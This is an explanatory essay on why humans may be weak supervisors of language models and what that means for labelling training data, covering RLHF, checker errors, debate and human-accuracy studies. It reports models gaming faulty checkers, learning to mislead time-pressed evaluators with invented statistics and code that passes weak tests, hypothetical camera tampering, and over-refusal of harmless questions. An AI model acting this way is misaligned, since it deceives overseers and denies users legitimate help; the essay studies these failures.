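# Humans as weak supervisors of language models, and what follows for labelling and selecting training data

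## How human judgements become training data

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further on examples of good and bad answers. For the first chat assistants, people wrote and judged these examples, which works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues argued in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that people will become weak supervisors of models that surpass them. A weak supervisor judges a task less accurately than the model could if it used all its knowledge. This might suggest that models should label the training data instead of people. Whether they should depends largely on how labels, especially wrong ones, affect the model during training.

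### The base model and its later training

Developers first train a *base model*, a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They use a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. Nobody labels anything at this stage because the text already contains the right continuation.

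A base model holds a great deal of knowledge but is poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training a Llama 3.1 model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

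Practitioners call this further training post-training. In its simplest form, *fine-tuning*, developers keep adjusting the parameters using a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want. How much post-training can add to a base model is an open question. Lambert describes an elicitation view, on which the ability is already in the base model and post-training only draws it out. He expects that view to fit only the lighter training recipes, because developers now spend far more computation on the later stages than they used to. The question matters for labelling because a label can be cruder if it only has to indicate which existing ability to use than if it has to teach something new.

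### Demonstrations, comparisons and correctness judgements

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors read prompts and wrote demonstrations of the answers the model should have given. The model then learned to predict these answers token by token, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also made *preference comparisons* for about 33,000 prompts, ranking several model answers to each one.

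The remaining kind of label is the correctness judgement, a verdict on one answer by itself. In a minimal example from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), a school arithmetic question is about ten boxes with equal numbers of pencils, a proposed solution gives five pencils per box, and the label is "True" or "False". Labellers can also mark each step of a solution separately, which can reveal when a right answer rests on bad reasoning.

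Comparisons came to outnumber demonstrations. Meta trained Llama 2's chat models, released in 2023, on nearly 30,000 demonstrations and 3 million human preference labels, according to Wen and colleagues. Comparisons are attractive partly because choosing between two answers is easier than writing a good one. But a comparison records only which answer is better. Lambert points out that every answer the labeller sees may be wrong, in which case the preferred one is only the least bad.

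### One comparison, from the screen to the model

Ouyang and colleagues give an example prompt, a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. For a prompt like this, the current model writes between four and nine stories, and a labeller ranks them. The labeller follows written instructions, which shape the result. OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model.

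Software then breaks the ranking into pairs, so four stories give six pairs and nine give 36. Each pair becomes a record that holds the prompt, the better story and the worse one, but not how much better it was. Lambert notes that an early interface at Anthropic let people choose among eight degrees of preference, but the training there still used only which response they preferred.

Next comes the *reward model*. OpenAI took a fine-tuned language model with 6 billion parameters, removed the last layer, which produces the next-token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number: a score $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The training rests on a simple assumption about how scores relate to choices, the Bradley-Terry model:

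$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the story the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. If two stories have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a story that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training minimises $-\log P$ over all the records, so each record pushes the preferred story's score up relative to the other's. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, because $P$ depends only on the difference between the two scores.

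Once trained on enough records, the reward model can score stories that no labeller has read, which is the reason for building it. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted labellers' choices 72.4% of the time for labellers whose judgements were used in training, and 69.6% of the time for labellers whose judgements were held out. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice would have.

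The last stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries things out and training makes whatever earned a high reward more likely. OpenAI drew on 31,000 prompts that carried no human label. For each one the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts the parameters towards answers with high scores. Leaving aside an optional term that keeps up the base model's general skills, the quantity to maximise is

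$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model as it stood after the demonstrations, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The penalty is there because the reward model is a stand-in for the labellers. Without it, training tends to find answers that the reward model scores highly and people would not.

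The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Developers can repeat it with fresh comparisons of the improved model's answers. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. But people never saw most of the answers that earned a reward during training. A labeller's judgement about the bear and the seal affects the final model only through whatever general pattern the reward model learned from it and thousands of other judgements.

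### What data curation adds

*Data curation*, the step between labelling and training, means deciding which examples and labels enter the training set, and correcting or weighting them. Much of it is simple filtering. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicate prompts, took at most 200 from any one user and screened out personal information. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its open model of that name, describes a stricter filter for code that runs on graphics chips. Models wrote several candidate programs per task, an automatic test rejected those that failed to compile or computed the wrong numbers, and NVIDIA kept the fastest of those that passed.

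Choosing how to filter training data is also a human judgement. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) records that, for a later model, NVIDIA discarded every piece of written-out reasoning shorter than 5,000 tokens because it judged that longer ones contain better developed argument. That may well be true on average, but the filter also means that the student never sees a short solution in that part of its training.

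Weighting is less visible. The InstructGPT loss divides each prompt's contribution by its number of pairs, so a prompt with 36 pairs counts no more than one with six. Relabelling means rechecking verdicts already given. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports an audit of 226,000 answers that automatic checkers had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, and repairing such verdicts raised the trained model's score from 51.82 to 54.46.

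Developers also choose what to send to labellers and who those labellers are. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) chooses answer pairs by active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples whose labels should be most useful. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that OpenAI tended to turn away candidate labellers who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This screening removes careless labellers but can't remove a mistake that the researchers share.

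### Who supplies the labels now

Labels now come from people, models and automatic checkers. A checker may compare a final answer with a reference, run unit tests (small programs that test whether a piece of code gives the expected output), or pass a formal proof to a program such as Lean that verifies every step. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but need preference labels and can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check.

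Automatic checkers are not completely reliable. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritings that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. The proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

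In the November 2026 revision of his book, Lambert writes that models now produce most demonstrations, because their answers are better than most human writers can supply at scale. For comparisons, he reports that academic studies find model-made preference labels do about as well as human ones, but that the leading laboratories still treat human labels as a competitive advantage. The exact balance between the two in the laboratories' latest models is not public. He adds that people are still needed to establish ground truth (the correct labels against which everything else is measured) and for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

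For the chat demonstrations in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the Chinese model GLM-5 wrote several answers to each prompt and a reward model picked the best. For software tasks, the reward was pass or fail on hidden tests. NVIDIA deleted each code repository's later history from the test environment so that the model could not look up the official fix. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a smaller model, whose reinforcement learning began with automatically checkable tasks and ended with RLHF, which was meant to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction.

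Some human judgement now goes into writing tasks and grading criteria rather than assessing individual answers. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with checkable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage of training, and tests it on tasks built by experts at the data company Surge AI. Training on the software tasks alone raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a programming benchmark, from 86.9% to 92.1%. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* how it becomes a reward. A model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights for the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. When an expert writes the rubric, the model applies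 that expert's judgement in thousands of verdicts that the expert never sees.

### Random and systematic errors

All of these sources make mistakes, and the damage depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose that 1,000 comparisons each pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and that the correct answer is longer in 900 of them. One group of labellers knows the subject but mislabels 100 pairs at random. The rule "correct is better" fits 900 of their labels, and a model could fit more only by memorising individual mistakes. Another group cannot follow the subject and always picks the longer answer, so it also mislabels exactly 100 pairs. But "longer is better" fits all 1,000 of this group's labels, while "correct is better" fits only 900. Collecting a million more labels from the first group would help a model trained on them, whereas a million more from the second would reinforce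 the model's preference for longer answers.

The first group makes *random errors*, which partly cancel over many examples. They weaken the signal but don't change its direction. For a checker that only marks answers right or wrong, Gupta and Joshi measure the remaining signal as $J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$, where $\rho^{+}$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts and $\rho^{-}$ is the share of right answers it rejects. In theory, a model keeps learning as long as $J$ is above zero, but more slowly. One experiment in their survey flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong, which the formula does not predict.

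*Systematic errors* depend on some feature of the question or the answer, so a model can learn them as a rule. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an otherwise perfect checker for sums with decimals. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using the format and caught up. Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. With a checker that passed anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, by Gupta and Joshi's account, against 85.6% with a clean checker. When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model began writing imitation computer code and inventing the output. These experiments used small models and artificial triggers, but the survey also includes a naturally occurring case, in which a model trained against a judge that favoured phrases introducing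 reasoning ended up producing "Thought Process:" as 94.26% of its answers.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), models trained to weigh harmlessness heavily refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a separate reward model penalised them. The error was therefore in the first reward model, but it is unclear whether its labels were wrong or it generalised badly from correct ones.

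Human preference labels are known to favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting and agreement with the user's stated beliefs, and Lambert warns that these biases pass easily into the final model. A weak supervisor's errors are probably systematic too. Burns and colleagues note that the mistakes in their weak labels depend on the example, because they come from what the supervisor cannot judge, and that this makes them much harder to deal with than evenly spread noise.

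## What makes a supervisor weak, and the argument that humans are

How weak a supervisor is depends on the task, the model, and the time and tools the supervisor has. A cardiologist might label answers about heart drugs very well and answers about shipping contracts poorly. The cardiologist will also do worse with one minute per answer than with an hour and a medical library.

### Weak compared with what

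Let $a$ be the share of examples that the supervisor labels correctly with the resources available, and $c$ the share that the model would get right if it used everything it knows. The supervisor is weak for that model on that task when

$$a(\text{supervisor}, \text{task}, \text{resources}) < c(\text{model}, \text{task}).$$

Burns and colleagues estimate $c$ by training the model on ground truth, and call the result the strong ceiling performance. They acknowledge that nobody will have ground truth for tasks that people cannot evaluate. Researchers can therefore measure a supervisor's weakness only on tasks where a better judge exists, which excludes the tasks that prompted the argument.

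Both quantities are averages, so a weak supervisor can know things the model doesn't. Suppose a model would get 90 of 100 questions right and a person only 80. The person is weak on this task but may be right on eight of the ten questions the model gets wrong.

General ability is also a poor predictor of which tasks a supervisor can judge. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tests how well one language model can help detect another's errors. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, checkers of the same size from a different model family did as well as a much stronger model. On TriviaQA, a set of open quiz questions, a larger capability advantage for the checker correlated with better detection (0.63). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, there was no significant trend.

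Time matters as much as knowledge. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of training a language model to read hundreds of pages of a company's records and identify the laws that the company broke. A lawyer may judge any single page very well but is still a weak supervisor if they have only twenty minutes to review all the records.

### Mistakes, ignorance, persuasion and predictable errors

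People use "weak" for at least four failings that need different remedies. One is making mistakes. The lawyer may misread a date and mark a correct answer as wrong, which a second reading would probably catch. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which treats a person questioning a language model as a verifier who works in rounds, distinguishes such mistakes from faults in the check itself. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

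A supervisor may also lack the knowledge to judge. If a violation depends on the chemistry of a waste sample, a lawyer who knows no chemistry can't recognise it, however many times they read the page. How much harm this does depends on the labelling form. If the form lets the lawyer answer "don't know", the data will have a gap, but if it forces a choice, the lawyer will probably go by something visible, such as how thorough the answer looks.

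A supervisor who has the knowledge to judge an answer can still be misled. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that a model trained against a judge with no reference answer can learn to make wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate. Judges from other model families can accept these wrong answers too. All these judges were models, but people who score answers create the same incentive. Accurate statements can also mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even when an oversight procedure reaches the correct verdict from accurate reports, the framing of the evidence can still shape how the judge interprets it. Whether a labeller is misled depends on the model as well as the labeller, so someone who judged last year's answers well may do worse on this year's.

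The last way a supervisor can be weak is by making systematic errors, which a model can easily predict and copy. Suppose the lawyer always accepts "no violation" when the file contains a signed safety certificate. Even if this makes the lawyer wrong in only 2% of cases, the model can learn the rule.

### A model that reports what people would say

This last worry predates the 2023 experiments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains it with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI system guards a diamond. One part predicts what the camera will show after a series of actions, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. A complicated plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. The system could hardly predict that video without working out what would really happen. The developers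 therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

People can reliably label only the scenes they can follow, and two different reporters fit those labels. The *direct translator* reports what the system has worked out. The *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, and each is asked whether the diamond is there, the direct translator answers "No" and the human simulator answers "Yes".

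Wrong labels favour the human simulator. If people label 10,000 scenes and a clever fake deceives them in three, the direct translator contradicts three labels and the human simulator contradicts none. Correcting those three labels only restores the tie, because both reporters then fit the data perfectly. Christiano and colleagues regard the tie as the more fundamental obstacle, since they see several promising ways to remove or tolerate errors in the data. Their worst-case analysis shows that good labels do not rule out a human simulator, but it does not show how often real training would produce one.

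They also credit earlier texts, including *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argues that the best possible predictor of a set of labels always works by modelling the user who gives them. Burns and colleagues call a version of this problem *imitation saliency*. Because future models will learn from human data, they will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, and so might simply reproduce human errors.

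### The argument that people will be weak supervisors

Burns and colleagues argue that people will be weak supervisors of models that surpass them. Developers currently reward behaviour that people rate highly, which works very well when people can tell good behaviour from bad. But models that surpass people will behave in ways that people cannot fully understand, so training that relies on human ratings may work poorly.

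The premise about current practice is correct, but such training doesn't need every individual label to be reliable, as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction. InstructGPT's labellers often disagreed with one another, yet the training worked. Developers also now use automatic checkers for part of the training, so the success of current models is no longer evidence about human judgement alone.

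To support the premise about future behaviour, Burns and colleagues imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People would have to judge whether the code follows the user's intentions and is safe to run, and whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to produce one label. Companies maintain programs of this size by spreading the checking over many people and years, but training needs thousands of labels. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that the work done by AI agents can grow with computing power, while oversight depends on people. In the paper's theoretical model, the share of work that people can verify therefore falls towards zero.

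Difficulty is a separate obstacle. Dividing a program among reviewers will not reveal a fault that arises only when two distant parts interact. A reviewer can at least run the code to test whether it does what the user asked, though tests are much worse at revealing whether it also does something else. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives the harder example of a big report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A report can't be run, so a labeller who does not understand the science has little to judge it by except the writing. The premise that humans are weak supervisors is therefore more convincing for long advisory work than for the code in the original example.

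### Whether people could still check the work

Even if people cannot judge such work by reading it, they might still supervise it well, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. For instance, finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply them to confirm the result. Research on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising increasingly powerful models accurately, tries to exploit this difference. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a verifier who cannot reproduce a computation may still be able to check the resulting claim, given an appropriate procedure.

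How much easier checking is depends on the claim. In the company records example, a lawyer can check "the company broke the emissions law, see page 212" in a few minutes, but has to read the whole file to check "the company broke no other law". In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. This can shorten the lawyer's work because an opponent that has found a violation can cite the page, but at least one of the models must have an incentive to cite it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that a user typically reviews one model's answer, with no opponent to point out what it left out. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* reports that when nobody knows whether any of the models can be trusted, recent procedures still require substantially more work from the verifier than debate does.

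Tools and other models can also help the person directly. A model can split a problem into smaller ones or criticise an answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest training an AI critic to point out how a human judgement might be wrong. The person can then decline to judge the doubtful cases, which is harmless as long as enough confident judgements remain.

This kind of help is less useful if the helper has the same blind spots as the model it checks. Suppose a person misses one bad answer in ten, and so does a checking model. If their misses are independent, one bad answer in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same answers, one in ten still gets through and everyone is more confident than before. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that when models verify models, the measured share of verifiable work can look stable while correlated errors increase.

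The MMLU result suggests that a checker from a different model family might avoid the problem, but that experiment tested only error detection. When a model is trained to satisfy a judge, its errors can become convincing to judges from other families too, so a method that works for spot checks may fail as a source of training labels.

Nobody knows how far assistance can help people supervise models much more capable than they are. *Transcript* (2026), by the LessWrong user gustaf, records a debate between Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate as an oversight method. Yudkowsky expected that current human institutions could not align superhuman AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. The argument that humans are weak supervisors should compare the model with a person who has the best help available, since people who are weak supervisors alone may be adequate with help.

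### Applying the argument to present models

Burns and colleagues were describing future models when they wrote, in announcing their work, that "relative to superhuman AI models, humans will be 'weak supervisors.'" They thought that AI vastly smarter than people could arrive within ten years. Applying their conclusion to a model in use today requires evidence about the particular task.

Such evidence is easier to find than it was in 2023. For example, Lambert reports that models now write better demonstrations than most people can supply at scale. But this compares people and models as writers, and a person who could not have written either of two answers may still rank them correctly. Even where people judge less accurately than the model could, that alone does not show that models should supply the labels.

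### Labels that report a fact and labels that set a target

The definition of weakness assumes that a correct label exists independently of the supervisor. This assumption holds for a *fact-reporting label*, which is meant to record a fact that doesn't depend on the labeller's opinion, but not for a *target-setting label*, which determines what counts as correct. Many labels do some of both.

| Question for the labeller | What makes a label right | How the labeller can go wrong |
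|---|---|---|
| Is this proof valid? | The rules of logic | By accepting a faulty step |
| Which answer would the company's researchers prefer? | The researchers' preferences | By misjudging the researchers |
| Would most people in this town find the joke offensive? | The attitudes of the town | By assuming that the town shares the labeller's taste |
| Which of these two letters do you want to send? | The labeller's own wish | By misunderstanding one of the letters |
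| Is this medical answer harmful? | Medical facts, and a decision about acceptable risk | By getting the medicine wrong |

A label that looks like a personal preference can be a factual claim. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* quotes InstructGPT's researchers as saying that they were aligning the model to "our preferences". The contractors who ranked the model's answers were therefore predicting what the researchers would prefer, and could be wrong about it. A researcher who ranked the same answers would have been setting the preferences that the contractors had to predict.

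In other projects, the labellers help decide how the system should behave. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* also describes "jury learning", in which the developer decides which people or groups should determine a system's verdicts, and in what proportions. Their labels count because of who the labellers are, much as votes do.

The difference affects how developers should treat disagreement among labellers. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) urges dataset creators to choose explicitly between surveying labellers' individual beliefs and having them all apply one belief set out in the guidelines. Disagreement is part of the result in a survey of beliefs, whereas a labeller who departs from guidelines that everyone is supposed to apply has made an error. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* therefore considers agreement scores and comparisons with the designers'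 own answers inappropriate when labellers represent a population.

Mixed labels cause trouble when the instructions don't separate the kinds of judgement involved. OpenAI asked its labellers to ensure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a labeller could reasonably wonder whether to apply company policy, a personal view or the standards of the community. This may partly explain why labellers in such projects often agree so little. The paper recommends splitting the judgement into separate dimensions. For the medical answer in the table, a doctor could say whether a dose is dangerous, and someone with the authority to set policy could decide whether the model should discuss dangerous doses.

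When the right answer is whatever the person wants, no model can judge more accurately than the person, so the definition of a weak supervisor does not apply. A model can predict which of two letters someone will choose, but if the person chooses the other one, the prediction was wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* mentions theoretical work on oversight that makes the same assumption. It treats the task as a computation that occasionally requires a human judgement, which is correct by definition.

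People can still choose badly by their own standards. They may not understand the options, they may choose differently the next day, or someone may have manipulated what they want. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who watches a ten-second advertisement, carefully chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make paperclips. Five years later the person decides that paperclips are great and devotes all their time to making them. Nothing in their later reasoning looks wrong to them. The manipulation is apparent only by comparison with the other advertisements they might have seen, almost none of which would have led them to the same conclusion.

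For target-setting labels, "weak" has to mean something like "different from what the person would have chosen with better information, more time and no manipulation". A model might be able to estimate that better choice, but there is no ground truth to check the estimate against.

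## How reliably people judge what models produce

Researchers can measure the accuracy of a label that reports a fact by comparing it with ground truth, wherever somebody can afford to establish that truth. They can also measure agreement by having two people label the same answer and checking whether the labels match, which is cheaper because it needs no ground truth. Many discussions of human labels confuse agreement with accuracy.

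### Agreement between experts

Suppose two labellers mark answers right or wrong, each is correct with probability $a$, and their mistakes are independent. They give the same label with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

because they match when both are right and also when both are wrong. Two labellers who are each right 82% of the time therefore agree on only about 70% of answers. Yet a majority vote among three such labellers is right about 91% of the time, so low agreement can go with quite usable labels. High agreement can also go with bad ones. Labellers who all pick the longer answer agree perfectly, including on every pair where the longer answer is wrong.

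Experts often disagree about professional work. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from real occupations, people from the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed 71% of the time. If there was a right answer and their mistakes were independent, each expert was right about 82% of the time. But there may have been no right answer, since two competent accountants can want different things from the same report. Scores also varied in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), where only 46.7% of pairs of human scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points of each other.

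Raw agreement can also look better than it is when one label is much more common. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers from five language models were correct, and pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average. But two of the models were right on fewer than 17% of the questions, and two physicians who marked nearly everything wrong would agree on most of those answers without reading them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

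$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. The physicians' average kappa was 0.61. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a medical benchmark, two physicians graded the same 911 items and had a kappa of 0.51.

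People agree far more when the question is narrower. In *MKA* (2026), pairs of people who judged answers to professional tasks against pass-or-fail criteria gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two annotators who compared 400 short answers with a reference answer reached a kappa of 0.95. In both cases, somebody else had already decided what a good answer contains. If that decision was wrong, everyone who applies it faithfully will agree on the wrong label.

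### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measures how accurately people judge answers from the same models before and after reinforcement learning. The reading task involved 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests.

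The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on this kind of question and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models' answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

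| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the worst case, the readers' judgments were less accurate than a coin toss. The readers tried at least as hard when judging the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

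The trained reading model invented more plausible statistics and quotations. It also kept its argument consistent, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

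The results from Wen and colleagues are good evidence that training on hurried judgements can produce answers that mislead people who are short of time. They are weaker evidence about the limits of human judgement, because the correct answers in the reading task came from three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit. The reward in the programming task also had an obvious gap, since it depended on only two simple tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

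### Haste and missing knowledge

If labellers make mistakes because they rush, a developer can pay for more time, more practice or more labellers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured some of the benefit in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They asked 475 people from an online pool to research whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. Across 1,918 sentences, 75.1% of individual verdicts were right. In a later round, after the pool had practised more, 82.7% were right.

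A majority vote in the first round, with about five verdicts per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, five people with 75% accuracy would have reached about 90%, so many people must have misjudged the same sentences. A model with a search engine did better than the crowd on this task, scoring 87.7%. Both were measured against labels from more careful human raters.

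Extra time is less useful to someone who lacks the knowledge to judge. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied contractors who reviewed code for OpenAI and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. They still caught substantially fewer planted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. The researchers attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to missing knowledge, for instance of a particular programming library, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

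A developer can pay for longer reviews. If a reviewer lacks the necessary knowledge, the developer usually needs a different one, though a reviewer with a free week could learn the library. If no living expert has that knowledge, neither a longer review nor a different reviewer will help.

Debate between models can help people judge claims outside their expertise. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave non-experts pairs of claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. The share who chose the right claim rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Questioning a single model that argued for one side didn't help.

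Even after the debate, people's accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's choices, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Five language models, given no instruction about what to believe, chose correctly between the same claims 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. Non-experts are weak supervisors on questions like these, with or without the help the experiment gave them.

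### What people do with a model's help

Early results for model-written critiques were encouraging. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had called "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree.

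The gap between 24% and 6% overstates how much reading a critique helps a reviewer, because the critic also selected which answers people looked at again. For a developer with limited money, that selection may be more useful than the critiques themselves.

Later experiments show that a model's help can make people less accurate. Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of displaying a fact-checking model's work on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was lowest. Showing only search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When people also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. Once participants had more practice, the quotations stopped helping, and the full display, which also showed the model's confidence, made them less accurate than people working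 alone.

The largest recent study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, possibly deceptive answers from models and plans that might be dangerous to carry out. A vote among three people was right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Both figures are low because the study kept only tasks on which a model had scored below 70%. The vote and Sonnet often failed on different items. Only the vote was right on 12.7% of all items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%.

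People corrected fewer of a model's errors when they had its help. In one arrangement, participants saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for people working alone. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The comparison is observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. Even so, a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that the human labels had become much closer to the model's, including its mistakes.

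Help has worked better where people could check each point against a document. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked the paperwork in court cases that the defendant had not contested. An assistant that cited the relevant passages raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their review time by 24% to 34%. This fits the fact-checking result, in which quotations helped people but verdicts misled them.

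People who notice a model's mistake don't always give a better label. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in a model's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings only 21% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 17% when it was right. A labelling project that records only the final rating would lose many of the objections.

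### Mistakes in answers that experts wrote

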